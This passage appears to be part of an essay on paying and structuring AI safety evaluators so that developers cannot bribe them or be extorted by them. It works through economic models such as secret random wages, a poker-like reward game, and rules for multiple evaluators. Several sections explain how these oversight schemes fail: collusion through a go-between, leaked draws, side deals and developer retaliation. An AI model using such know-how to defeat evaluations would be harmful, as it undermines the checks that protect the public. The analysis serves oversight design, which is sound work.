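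Polinsky and Shavell worked out when an enforcer who earns rewards would frame an innocent person. If the chance of exposure is *q*<sub>f</sub>, framing is profitable when the reward exceeds *q*<sub>f</sub>*F*/(1 − *q*<sub>f</sub>). In one of their examples, the fine for an offence is $10,000. Rewards above $638 make framing worthwhile, but stopping bribery takes a reward of at least $8,000, so no reward prevents both. The best choice is $638, which leaves bribery in place. In another version, enforcers have fewer chances to frame people and would settle for smaller bribes. The best reward is then $9,600, which stops bribery but lets enforcers extort $9,386 from each innocent person they are in a position to frame.

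If an AI evaluator could gain a $98 million reward by reporting a flaw and would lose only $10 million in pay if caught inventing one, it would profit from inventing flaws unless the overseer could expose more than about 90% of them. That detection rate may be feasible for claims based on hard evidence but is much less so for judgements about how serious a flaw is, so an evaluator might report a real but minor problem as a serious one.

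The evaluator could also threaten to report an invented violation unless an innocent developer pays. The threat is believable only if the evaluator would gain by carrying it out, so a reward too small to encourage false reports does not encourage this extortion either. A larger reward gives the evaluator more to gain from reporting, and so a reason to demand more for staying quiet.

Extortion also weakens developers' reason to be careful. A developer that expects to pay $20 million whether or not its model is safe gains less from making it safe. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that the state should not punish extortion, because an enforcer who can no longer extort money will frame the victim instead, which is worse. They acknowledged that this may not hold if framing takes effort, or if victims cannot tell an empty threat from a real one. Both conditions seem likely in AI evaluation, so their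 result is a weak argument for tolerating extortion there.

Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, found that appointing an evaluator early can limit extortion. In their model, all the supervisor's evidence is soft, so a supervisor hired after the agent has finished working is useless, but one hired beforehand can promise the agent not to extort money later. If the principal rewards both of them when the project succeeds, the supervisor has a reason to make that promise, since an agent who expects extortion will not work hard. This favours appointing AI evaluators early in development. But it also requires a public sign of success that reflects the developer's care, and a long period without a disaster may reflect only luck.

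Rewards also change what evaluators look for. Polinsky and Shavell warn that an enforcer paid for catching violators will neglect work that helps overall enforcement but earns no personal credit, such as sharing information with colleagues. AI evaluators paid for verified flaws would probably concentrate on attacks that are easy to demonstrate. They would have less reason to publish their methods, or to spend months studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

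Without a reward, though, an evaluator may not search very hard. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modelled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. This is probably because the hope of a bribe motivates the inspector to search, and the penalty removes that motive without replacing it. They still concluded that society should eliminate bribery, because bribes are an inefficient way to pay for inspections. This suggests that an overseer that introduces heavy penalties for corrupt AI evaluators should also pay for thorough searching.

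### Paying for accuracy

An overseer could instead pay a bonus when a report proves accurate, for example when a back-check confirms it. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat included such bonuses. An evaluator paid for accuracy gains nothing by inventing flaws that the check would expose.

However, an accuracy bonus protects against bribery no better than a wage does. An evaluator that suppresses a finding loses the bonus only if the overseer learns the truth, so each dollar of bonus raises the bribe needed by *q* dollars. In the example, a $10 million accuracy bonus raises it by $2 million, while a $10 million reward for a finding raises it by $10 million. Paying for accuracy therefore makes most sense where evidence is soft and fabricated findings are a greater danger than suppressed ones, or where back-checks are frequent enough to make *q* high.

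### Bonuses for tax inspectors in Punjab

In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) ran a large field experiment to test what happens when officials who may be taking bribes start to earn rewards. They worked with the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan, which divides the province's cities into 482 areas and has a team of three collect the tax in each. Teams often knew how much tax was due on a property, but could take a bribe to record a rented house as owner-occupied or leave a building off the register.

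Khan and colleagues randomly assigned 218 areas to one of three bonus schemes, which ran for up to two years. The first paid the team between 20% and 40% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark. The second used the same formula but added or subtracted about three-quarters of a base salary based on an independent survey of assessment accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction. In the third, senior officials divided the bonuses using a wider range of criteria.

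Revenue grew by about 41% over two years in the areas with bonuses and 28% in the others. The simple revenue scheme did best. But the going rate for a bribe also rose by about a third, or roughly $6. This estimate is imprecise and comes from asking property owners what people with similar properties paid. Owners also reported more frequent bribes.

These two results are consistent. If an inspector earns 30 cents for every dollar of tax collected, an owner who wants to evade a dollar can still offer 50 cents, and both gain. The bonus raises the price of a bribe, but it prevents a deal only where the owner and inspector were already nearly indifferent to making one, perhaps because one of them feared punishment. In the average area with bonuses, the team added or revalued about 83 more properties than in a comparison area, only a few percent of the total. These properties accounted for most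 of the extra revenue, and their owners did not report the higher bribes.

In the $100 million example, a reward of $30 million would raise the evaluator's price from $2 million to $32 million. The developer would pay more, and the public would still not learn about the flaw. A reward below the stake can help if evaluators differ in their fear of detection or their moral reluctance to take a bribe, because it leads some of them to report honestly. Otherwise, it mostly increases what the evaluator earns by suppressing the flaw.

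The experiment is more reassuring about invented findings. The teams' revised assessments were close to the independent survey's values, not above them. Appeals were rare, and no more common in areas with bonuses. But the tax follows a formula based on visible features such as floor area and use, and owners can contest it. AI evaluators often have no such formula, so the result applies best to flaws that others can reproduce.

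Assessments were no more accurate in areas with the accuracy payments than elsewhere, and may have been slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence against paying for accuracy in general, because the scheme mixed accuracy with taxpayer satisfaction and rewarded teams by rank, so a team could not easily tell how much it would gain by correcting one assessment.

### What if a good evaluator leaves nothing to find?

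Rewards for findings have another possible weakness even if nobody takes bribes. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models AI companies that race to develop a new capability and can go faster by neglecting safety. Auditors can either invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or do cheap audits that catch nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how safe to be, but the government cannot tell the two kinds apart.

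Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under *adversarial incentives*, auditors earn bounties for catching unsafe companies. Under *vigilant incentives*, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

Suppose good methods cost the auditor 1 unit more than cheap ones, and the payment is 1.2 units. A company facing a good auditor behaves safely, so under a bounty the auditor catches nobody and loses 1 unit. An auditor with cheap methods also catches nobody, but breaks even. With vigilant incentives, the good auditor keeps the payment and gains 0.2 units, while the auditor with cheap methods lets an unsafe company through and has to return the payment.

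Bova and colleagues simulated auditors and companies that gradually copy the most profitable strategies. Under bounties, auditors stopped investing and companies became unsafe again. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors kept investing. Making just a fifth of the incentive a bounty undermined the good audits. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on law enforcement, credits Polinsky (1980) with a similar argument, that enforcers paid per detection may hold back because strong deterrence would reduce their income.

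The case against bounties depends heavily on the assumption that a company can make itself safe whenever it faces a good auditor. But real AI models have flaws that their developers did not choose and do not know about. Casper et al.'s 179 findings of significant risk suggest that evaluators will not run out of flaws to find. If one careful developer in ten has an accidental flaw, and good methods find 60% of such flaws, a bounty of about 17 units would cover the extra cost of a good audit. The government would pay it in 6% of audits, at an average cost of about 1 unit per audit.

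Vigilant incentives also depend on the generous assumption that the government always learns when an auditor has missed something. If it learns only a fifth of the time, an auditor with cheap methods keeps the payment in four cases out of five. The payment then has to exceed 5 units, instead of 1, to make good methods worthwhile. Bova and colleagues recognise that their proposal requires strong government monitoring of AI companies. In their simulations, the proposal also worked less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

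Bova and colleagues did not model bribery, but they warn that a company's rewards to an auditor could outweigh anything the government offers. A vigilant incentive enters the price formula as part of *w*, so its protection against a bribe depends on *q*, while a bounty counts in full. The better choice therefore depends on whether the overseer worries more about evaluators hiding flaws they find or never looking for them. Some proposals for AI auditing would ban payment contingent on findings. This would rule out bounties but still let an overseer take back an evaluator's pay if its report proves false.

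## What is gained by keeping evaluators' rewards random and secret?

A developer that knows the smallest bribe an evaluator would accept can offer exactly that much. If the overseer sets part of the evaluator's pay at random and tells only the evaluator the result, the developer has to guess this amount, and it may offer too little or decide that no bribe is worth offering. In theory, such schemes can prevent bribery at half the cost of a fixed reward, or less.

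### Why would a profitable bribe fall through?

Suppose the developer in the $100 million example faces an evaluator whose price is either $10 million or $90 million, with equal probability. If both sides knew the price, they would always make a deal. If only the evaluator knows it, an offer just above $90 million always succeeds but gains the developer only about $10 million. An offer just above $10 million succeeds half the time and gains the developer about $45 million on average. The developer therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the evaluator refuses it and reports the flaw.

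If every evaluator had a known price of $50 million, which is the average here, the developer would bribe all of them. An evaluator whose price is $90 million cannot get a larger bribe by announcing it, because an evaluator whose price is $10 million would also claim $90 million.

### A secret wage

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, worked out how little an overseer could pay if it created this uncertainty on purpose. In their simplest case, misconduct brings the developer a gain *g*, perhaps by letting it skip expensive safety work, and an adverse report costs it a larger amount, *k*. The evaluator always notices misconduct. It earns *w* more than it could elsewhere and loses this premium with probability *q* if it hides misconduct, so the smallest bribe it would accept is *qw*. The developer makes a single bribe offer, which the evaluator accepts or refuses.

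If the developer knows the wage, misconduct followed by a bribe leaves it with *g* − *qw*. The overseer can deter misconduct by setting the wage at *g*/*q*, because the bribe then uses up the developer's whole gain. This wage would not stop a developer that had already misbehaved from offering a bribe, since it would pay up to *k* for silence.

Now suppose the wage is secret, and let *F*(*b*) be the probability that the evaluator's price is below *b*. A developer that misbehaves and offers *b* can expect

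*g* − *k* + (*k* − *b*) × *F*(*b*).

It gains *g* and loses *k*, but with probability *F*(*b*) it avoids that loss by paying *b*. Misconduct is unprofitable if this sum is zero or less for every possible offer, which requires

*F*(*b*) ≤ (*k* − *g*)/(*k* − *b*).

The cheapest distribution makes the two sides equal for every offer between 0 and *g*. If *k* is $100 million and *g* is $50 million, half of all evaluators have a price of zero and would accept a tiny bribe, two-thirds would accept $25 million, and all would accept $50 million. The developer's average profit from misconduct is zero in each case.

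The average price under this distribution is

*g* − (*k* − *g*) × ln(*k*/(*k* − *g*)).

When *g* is half of *k*, this equals (1 − ln 2) × *g*, or about 31% of *g*. With a detection probability of 0.2, the fixed wage would be $250 million and the average secret wage about $77 million. A cruder scheme that gives half the evaluators $250 million and the rest nothing extra saves 50%.

These savings disappear if evaluators can prove what they earn. Well-paid evaluators would show the developer their contracts to get larger bribes, and the developer would infer that the others would accept less. It could then pay each evaluator the smallest bribe it would accept, about $15 million on average, and keep $35 million of its $50 million gain. Without such proof, the bargaining method matters less. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang allow any bargaining procedure and find that evaluators still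 cannot fully reveal their wages, because a badly paid evaluator gains by posing as a well-paid one.

The scheme has a more serious weakness for AI. In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out that it breaks down if a well-behaved developer can still end up with damaging evidence against it. A developer with an accidental flaw has no misconduct to give up, and in the example it can offer the evaluator a tiny bribe and avoid a $100 million loss half the time. Many flaws that evaluators find in AI models are probably accidental, so a secret wage is better suited to deterring deliberate violations, such as a developer misreporting its own test results.

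### What if the developer is already guessing?

Even without random rewards, developers often do not know how large a bribe an evaluator would require, because they do not know how strongly it objects to lying. In that case, adding random pay can make bribery easier.

Suppose that pay raises the bribe every evaluator would require by $20 million, and the developer offers $50 million. Evaluators accept if their moral objections are worth less than $30 million to them. If the overseer instead adds either nothing or $40 million at random, the cut-off becomes $50 million for half the evaluators and $10 million for the other half. Some evaluators with objections worth $10 million to $30 million now refuse, but some with objections worth $30 million to $50 million now accept. Randomizing pay reduces the number who accept only if more evaluators are in the lower range than in the higher one.

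Ortner and Chassang prove a general version of this. For a given budget, random pay is best if moral objections become less common as they get larger, all the way up to *k*, and a fixed wage is best if they become more common. They also show that some randomness helps whenever the developer's best offer under a fixed wage is no more than half of *k*.

If most AI evaluators strongly object to lying, random pay could therefore backfire by making some of them cheap enough to bribe. Ortner and Chassang show how an overseer could learn which kind of pay works better. The overseer would pay evaluators different secret amounts, see which amounts produce more reports of misconduct, and shift its budget towards those. It must compare evaluators working under the same scheme at the same time, because a fall in total reports after a change of scheme could mean either less misconduct or more bribery.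 This method needs many comparable evaluations, and with only a handful of frontier developers, an overseer would collect them slowly.

### Making the developer wary of a deal

A secret wage leaves the developer unsure only about how large a bribe the evaluator would require. The overseer can also make the developer's payoff depend on the same secret, so that an evaluator's willingness to accept a bribe is a bad sign for the developer. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), so buyers worry about any car whose owner is keen to sell.

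Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, use this idea to prevent collusion without paying the evaluator anything on average. One of their examples, scaled up to the $100 million flaw, works as follows. The overseer asks both the developer and the evaluator whether the model is flawed, and punishes both heavily if they disagree. It also tosses a coin and tells only the evaluator the result. The coin determines who gains from which verdict:

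| Coin | Both say "flawed" | Both say "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Evaluator gains $55 million, developer loses $110 million | Evaluator loses $55 million, developer gains $110 million |
| Tails | Evaluator loses $55 million, developer gains $110 million | Evaluator gains $55 million, developer loses $110 million |

If the model is flawed and the coin came up heads, lying costs the evaluator $110 million, so it will not accept a smaller bribe. If the coin came up tails, the evaluator would want to lie, but the lie would turn the developer's $110 million gain into a $110 million loss. That $220 million difference is more than the $100 million that suppression is worth to the developer. An offer below $110 million therefore attracts only evaluators whose coin came up tails, and the developer would lose money by dealing with them. A higher offer attracts all evaluators, so the coin's effects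 on the developer cancel out on average, but the developer has then paid at least $110 million for something worth $100 million.

This design works even with soft evidence because it relies on verdicts, not proof. But it assumes that the developer and evaluator both know whether the model is flawed. Von Negenborn and Pollrich also do not rule out outcomes in which both falsely say "safe". The penalty for disagreeing may encourage this, since an evaluator that expects the developer to lie has a reason to give the same answer.

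The evaluator must also be able to cover a loss of $55 million, which a small nonprofit could not do. Von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme can protect the evaluator from losses by making its bonuses rare, but the developer's possible penalty must then be extremely large. They think protecting both sides at once is generally impossible.

For hard evidence, Stapenhurst and Clausen describe a version in which nobody can lose money. The overseer again tosses a coin and tells only the evaluator the result. If the evaluator reports the flaw, the overseer pays the evaluator $50 million after heads, or pays the *developer* $100 million after tails. A bribe below $50 million attracts only an evaluator who saw tails, and in that case the developer would have received $100 million from an honest report. A bribe of $50 million or more attracts any evaluator but leaves the developer with at most $50 million,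 the average it could expect without a deal. Slightly larger prizes make the developer better off without a bribe. The overseer pays about $75 million on average, instead of the $100 million that a plain reward would cost.

A secret with more possible values than a coin toss reduces the cost further. But Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that if only one side has a secret, the overseer must still pay at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the stake on average.

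### A game of poker

The cost falls to half the stake if both sides have secrets. Stapenhurst and Clausen's design resembles poker, with the evaluator and the developer as players and the overseer as dealer. Adapted to the $100 million flaw, a simple version has three steps:

1. The overseer privately sends each player a "hand", a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the evaluator reports no flaw, the developer releases the model and nobody wins a prize.
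3. If the evaluator proves there is a flaw, the overseer blocks the release and both players reveal their hands in a "showdown". A player wins $101 million if half its hand is at least as high as the other player's whole hand. Otherwise nobody wins.

The rule that halves a player's hand lowers the overseer's average payout to $50.5 million, because each player wins only a quarter of the time. Without the rule, the higher hand would always win and the overseer would pay $101 million after every finding, which is no cheaper than a plain reward.

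The players can share $100 million by hiding the flaw, or about $50 million on average by going to a showdown. Even so, a player with a strong enough hand would refuse to split the $100 million equally. An evaluator with the best possible hand, 1, wins the showdown if the developer's hand is below 0.5. That gives it an even chance of $101 million, worth $50.5 million on average, which is more than the $50 million it would get from the split. An evaluator with any hand above about 0.99 would also refuse, as would a developer with such a hand.

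Each player can work this out, so each knows that an opponent still willing to deal has a hand below 0.99. A hand of 0.99 is now the best against such opponents, and it wins half the time. Everyone with a hand above about 0.98 then refuses too. The reasoning repeats until nobody accepts a deal.

*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) gives a short proof that an unequal split fails as well. Suppose the evaluator would accept a share *s* of the stake with any hand up to *E*, and the developer would accept the rest with any hand up to *D*. An evaluator holding *E* beats a willing developer with probability *E*/(2*D*), so it accepts only if *s* is greater than *E*/(2*D*). Likewise, a developer holding *D* accepts only if 1 − *s* is greater than *D*/(2*E*). Multiplying the two conditions gives *s*(1 − *s*) > 1/4, which is impossible because *s*(1 − *s*)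 is never more than 1/4.

### Why the handicap has to be random

So far the players can only accept or refuse a given split. A trusted go-between, which Stapenhurst and Clausen call the mafia, could defeat this version of the game. It pays each player $10 million to join and asks both for their hands. If either hand wins, it tells the evaluator to report the flaw, and the winner collects the prize. If neither wins, it tells the evaluator to hide the flaw and takes the developer's $100 million gain. The players have no reason to lie because they still receive every prize they would have won. The go-between makes an average profit of $30 million, and half of all flaws stay hidden.

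The go-between succeeds because knowing both hands is enough to tell whether anyone will win. Stapenhurst and Clausen's full design prevents this by replacing the fixed handicap of one half with a random number between 0 and 1, which the overseer hides until the showdown. A player wins if its hand multiplied by the handicap is at least as high as the other hand. With hands of 0.8 and 0.6, the higher hand wins only if the handicap is at least 0.75, which has a one-in-four chance.

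The go-between can no longer tell when honesty would earn no prize. The players also have a new reason to lie to it, because exaggerating a hand may send them to a showdown they could win. The go-between therefore has to pay for honest answers. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that these payments, averaged over all hands, use up the entire gain from hiding flaws, and that the extra $1 million in the prize leaves the go-between with a loss. Since a go-between could imitate any method of bargaining, the proof also covers haggling, auctions and arbitration. The average payout is still $50.5 million, and the overseer can bring it as close to $50 million as it likes by shrinking the extra $1 million.

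They also prove that no scheme can block every deal for less than half the stake if the overseer cannot fine either player. The argument again starts from an equal split. In a scheme that works, a player must eventually refuse this split whatever hand they hold. A player whose hand leads them to refuse in the first round must expect more than half the stake in prizes. One who refuses in the second round must expect more than half the stake in the cases where the other player would still have accepted, and so on. Each round accounts for a different set of pairs of hands, and the overseer must pay more than half the stake on average for each set. Once players refuse with every hand, the sets cover every possible pair, so the overseer's average payment over all pairs is also more than half the stake.

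### What each design costs

The game also works with more players, and gets cheaper as they are added. A player wins only if its hand, after the handicap, is at least as high as every other player's. With *n* players on equal terms, the average payout is 1/*n* of the stake. The developer counts as a player, so a game with two evaluators has three players.

| Design | Average payout per $1 of stake | Bribery budget withstood for an average payout of $50 million |
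|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | $1 | $50 million |
| Coin toss that only the evaluator sees | $0.75 | $67 million |
| Any scheme in which only one side has a secret | At least $0.632 | At most $79 million |
| Poker with one evaluator | $0.50 | $100 million |
| Poker with *n* players | $1/*n* | $50*n* million |

The payout is the total the overseer pays the developer and evaluators after a reported finding. The last two rows omit the small extra sum that breaks ties.

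The result for *n* players requires all the evaluators to have the same evidence, so that suppressing it needs everyone's consent. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what the overseer should pay if only some evaluators find the flaw. This is a large gap for AI, where different teams test a model in different ways and often find different things.

The averages can also mislead an overseer about how much money it needs. In the two-player game, the overseer pays nothing half the time and $101 million the other half, so it needs access to the full prize and could not run the game on a fixed budget of $50 million.

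If the overseer can fine the developer, the cost falls much further. Stapenhurst and Clausen calculate that with a maximum fine of *M* times the stake, a scheme with one secret can cost as little as 1/(*M* + 1) of the stake. For example, suppose the stake is $100 million and the maximum fine is $900 million. If a flaw is reported, there is a one-in-ten chance that the evaluator receives $100 million and the developer pays $900 million. Otherwise, the developer receives $100 million. The average cost is $10 million. The largest AI developers could pay such a fine, but a court would probably object to deciding it by lottery.

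### Should a developer be paid when its model fails?

In the poker game with one evaluator, the developer gets half of the expected payout. If a flaw in its model is proven, the developer has a one-in-four chance of receiving $101 million from the overseer. Voters might find this hard to accept, and the possible payment also makes failure less costly, so the developer has less reason to avoid flaws.

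Stapenhurst and Clausen deal with the incentive problem by "rigging" the game so that the developer tends to get worse hands. In their example, a company wants to build a hotel that would earn it £10 million. It can spend £2 million on wildlife habitats, which lowers the chance that an auditor finds damaging evidence from 35% to 10%. The company values approval at £10.1 million, so it will spend the money only if its expected prize after an adverse report is at most £2.1 million. The ordinary game would give it £2.525 million, which is too much. The rigged game gives the company exactly £2.1 million and the auditor £2.989 million, for a total of £5.089 million, only about 1% more than the ordinary game costs.

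Stronger rigging costs more. If the public would tolerate an expected prize of only $1 million for the developer of the $100 million flaw, the formula gives the evaluator an expected $81 million, for a total of $82 million. This eliminates most of the saving over a plain reward.

A $98 million reward makes inventing flaws profitable unless the overseer can expose about 90% of them. The poker game reduces this temptation. An evaluator with an average hand and $10 million in pay to lose expects about $25 million from a report, so the overseer would need to expose about 71% of invented flaws, or about 83% if the evaluator has the best hand. These rates are still demanding for soft evidence, and Stapenhurst and Clausen say their design can cope with invented evidence only if inventing it is costly enough. Setting the odds against the evaluator would reduce the temptation further, but would increase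 the developer's prize.

### Can anyone keep the secret?

The game fails if players can prove what hands they hold. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest also giving each player a set of fake hands, so that showing a hand proves nothing. The players must also look at their hands, because two players who agreed not to look would each expect only $25 million from a showdown and would therefore agree to split the $100 million.

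The players must also be unable to make side deals over prizes. If they could agree to share any prize either of them won, a strong hand would no longer be a reason to refuse to collude. This could be a problem for a nonprofit evaluator that publishes its accounts, since the developer could see whether the evaluator had won a prize and demand a share.

Everyone also has to trust the overseer. It could save $101 million by falsely claiming the handicap was too low for anyone to win, and neither player could tell. In *Credible Mechanisms*, a study of auctions, Akbarpour and Li (2018) call a mechanism credible if whoever runs it has no reason to break its rules, even in ways that no single participant would detect. The poker game is not credible unless somebody can verify the draw.

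Ortner and Chassang propose a partial remedy, in which the overseer fixes its total budget before dividing it among evaluators, so that it saves nothing by giving them all low wages. Von Negenborn and Pollrich offer another, adjusting the evaluator's base pay so that the overseer's expected spending is the same whatever it draws. Casinos use a third, certified software and regular inspections. But the person who runs the draw could also take a bribe. If a dealer leaked the handicap, a go-between could beat the game again. Stapenhurst and Clausen admit that they have replaced the assumption of an incorruptible auditor with that of an incorruptible casino. They think a cryptographic system could replace the dealer, based on methods for playing poker remotely and for voting without a receipt that a voter could sell, but they have not built one.

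### Cautious evaluators and repeated dealings

The calculations so far assume that players care only about average winnings. An evaluator that dislikes risk may prefer a certain $50 million to an even chance of $101 million. If the value it places on money grows with the square root of the amount, it would give up the certain $50 million only for an even chance of at least $200 million. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest raising the prizes to compensate, or making bribes the riskier choice by randomising what players receive when the evaluator reports *no* flaw.

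The game also leaves little room for error, because even an evaluator with the best hand gains only $0.5 million on average by refusing an equal split. Any benefit that the overseer has not counted can therefore make collusion worthwhile. For instance, free early access worth $5 million to the evaluator would give the company and the evaluator $105 million to share, so the prize would have to exceed that amount. A reputation for being agreeable may be worth much more when the same few companies and evaluators expect to meet every year. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest assigning auditors at random or combining several projects into one game, but note that random assignment is difficult when there are few auditors or only a few large firms.

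They also assume that nobody can punish a player for refusing a bribe. An AI developer often can, by not inviting the evaluator back. Suppose future access is worth $20 million to the evaluator, and the developer can credibly threaten to withdraw it after an adverse report. An evaluator with the best hand would then expect $30.5 million from reporting the flaw, so it would accept $50 million to hide it. The overseer would have to secure the evaluator's access before a secret reward could work.

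### Has anyone tried it?

None of these papers reports a field trial of secret random rewards. In 2023, Clausen and Stapenhurst wrote that their game might be usable in practice, but "more as a starting point", for example to encourage competition between monitors.

The closest real case that Ortner and Chassang cite is Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. Contractors could not tell ordinary inspectors from undercover officers, who would be much harder to corrupt. The arrests fit the model's prediction that some people will offer low bribes despite the risk, but they do not show whether bribery became less common. The officers also differed from ordinary inspectors in much more than their pay. Von Negenborn and Pollrich compare their design to mystery shoppers, who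 secretly assess a company's staff, and to audits in which the company does not know whether the auditors chose it at random or because its data looked suspicious.

An overseer of AI could probably start with a simple scheme suggested by Ortner and Chassang, which varies how closely the overseer scrutinises each evaluator instead of varying pay. This is fairer, since scrutiny is little burden to an honest evaluator, whereas evaluators who resent random pay might become more willing to take bribes. The overseer would privately tell some evaluators that it will check their work closely and others that it will not. The developer would not know which kind it faced, so it would not know how large a bribe to offer. Ordinary random checks do not create this uncertainty, because an evaluator that doesn't know whether it will be checked sets its price by the average chance of a check, which the developer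 can also estimate.

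## Do several evaluators cost more to bribe than one?

If only one evaluator tests a model, the developer has to bribe only that evaluator to stay silent. If several test it, the developer may have to bribe several, but how many depends on what the overseer does when evaluators disagree.

### How many evaluators have to stay silent?

Suppose three evaluators independently test a model with a serious flaw. Each finds the flaw with probability 0.7 and would hide it for $20 million. If the overseer acts on any adverse finding, the developer has to bribe everyone who found the flaw. The bribes cost $60 million if all three found it, and $42 million on average. The chance that all three honestly miss the flaw is 0.3³, or 2.7%, compared with 30% for one evaluator.

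If the overseer follows the majority instead, the developer can tolerate one adverse report. Even when all three evaluators have found the flaw, the developer only needs to bribe two of them, for $40 million, and the average cost of bribery falls to $22.5 million. The majority also misses the flaw 21.6% of the time without any bribery, which is not much better than a single evaluator.

The drawback of acting on any single evaluator's finding is more false alarms. If each of three evaluators wrongly reports a serious flaw in 5% of safe models, this rule will delay 14.3% of safe models, compared with 0.7% under majority rule.

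| When the overseer acts | Flaw honestly missed | Cost of silence if every evaluator finds the flaw | Average cost of silence | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator reports (only one tests) | 30% | $20 million | $14 million | 5% |
| Any of three reports | 2.7% | $60 million | $42 million | 14.3% |
| Two of three report | 21.6% | $40 million | $22.5 million | 0.7% |
| All three report | 65.7% | $20 million | $6.9 million | 0.01% |

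These are the costs when the developer knows which evaluators have found the flaw. If it doesn't know, it might offer a bribe to an evaluator that has found nothing, and that evaluator would then learn there is something to find.

None of these rules would deter bribery if $100 million were at stake. At $20 million per bribe, at least five evaluators would have to find the flaw for the bribes to cost as much as the stake. With nine evaluators, there is a 90% chance that five or more find it, but the nine would also raise false alarms on 37% of safe models.

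An overseer can cut false alarms by having someone reproduce each finding before acting on it, which works well for repeatable attacks. But if one outside evaluator does all the reproducing, the developer only has to bribe that evaluator, so it would be better for the overseer to rerun the attacks.

Whether a strict rule is worth its false alarms depends on how much harm a flawed model would do. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, gives a condition for two decision-makers, based on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. Requiring both to approve a project is better than accepting either one's approval if

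(1 − *ν*) × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *V* > *ν* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) × *W*.

Here *ν* (nu) is the share of projects that are good, *p*₁ is the chance that a decision-maker approves a bad project, *p*₂ is the chance that it rejects a good one, *V* is the harm from a bad project and *W* is the benefit of a good one. Requiring both approvals is better if a flawed release does more than about twice as much harm as a safe release does good, assuming the error rates above and that nine in ten models are safe. Laffont thought that threats to public health or security would favour this rule.

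### Two officials with a veto

The arithmetic also depends on evaluators deciding separately. Schikora (2011) tested joint decisions in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. The four-eyes principle is a common anti-corruption rule requiring at least two people to handle a decision.

In Schikora's game, played by 192 people in Munich, one player could send money to an official. The official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or return a favour that was costly to the public. The same players met for ten rounds. Some officials decided alone, while others decided in pairs and could chat online for a minute if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

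Officials who decided alone completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. Pairs completed them 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had decided independently at the 25% rate, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Bribers offered more when the officials had to split the money.

Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out what earned more in the long run. An official who kept the money and did nothing earned more in that round, but the briber was then less likely to pay again. An AI developer and two evaluators who work together every year would be in a similar position. The stakes in the game were very small, and officials ran no risk of exposure, so the percentages probably would not hold for real evaluations. Still, the result is a good reason to stop evaluators from discussing their verdicts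 before each has filed a report.

Adding a second person on the briber's side may reduce bribery slightly. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that a second person made no difference in a single round of a bribery game but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This is weak support for requiring two of a developer's employees to approve any payment or job offer to an evaluator.

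### Dividing the work

The overseer can also give each evaluator a different part of the job. Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can make corrupt deals less attractive, so the government needs to spend less on preventing them.

Suppose a model may have a cyberattack flaw, a biological flaw or both, and either would delay its release. Hiding the cyberattack flaw is worth $100 million to the developer if nothing else delays the release. If a biological flaw will delay it anyway, hiding the cyberattack flaw is worth only $20 million, because the developer still saves on repairs and avoids bad publicity.

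An evaluator that tests for both flaws knows which case it is in and can charge accordingly. One that tests only for the cyberattack flaw can't tell, so it risks a refusal if it asks for more than $20 million. If it wants to be sure of a deal, it will ask for at most $20 million, and a reward of $20 million for reporting the flaw is enough to stop it from taking the bribe.

Each evaluator can also reduce the bribe the other can get. When the biological evaluator reports honestly, the other's silence is worth $80 million less to the developer. If both have found flaws, they compete for the same money, because the developer will not pay them more in total than hiding both flaws is worth.

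Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever its private information. The example depends heavily on this assumption. If the biological test comes back clean nine times in ten, an evaluator willing to risk a refusal would ask for $100 million and usually get it. If the developer makes the offer, it may already know that the biological test was clean and be willing to pay up to $100 million. A $20 million reward would fail in both cases.

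Separation has other drawbacks. An evaluator that sees only part of a model may miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, and several evaluators have to learn the same systems. Laffont advised developing countries with few trained regulators to start with centralised regulation and divide it later. AI evaluation has a similar shortage, with perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

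Dividing the work can make evaluators search harder, though. Laffont describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an investigator's pay depends on the final decision. An investigator who has found evidence for one side has no reason to look for evidence on the other, since the new evidence would cancel out the old and they would lose the reward. Two investigators, one for each side, do not have this problem. An overseer of AI could have one evaluator look for flaws and another look for evidence that the safeguards work.

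### A reward for exposing a colleague

Evaluators who examine the same thing can also act as checks on each other. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes a design in which the principal sends two auditors, who both learn the truth and obtain proof. If only one reports wrongdoing, the principal rewards that auditor and punishes the other. If the reports agree, the principal does neither.

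With a $100 million stake, the developer can offer each evaluator at most $50 million, so a reward and a penalty of $51 million each are enough. An evaluator offered $50 million faces these outcomes:

| | The other evaluator reports the flaw | The other evaluator hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | $0 | $51 million |
| Hide the flaw | −$1 million | $50 million |

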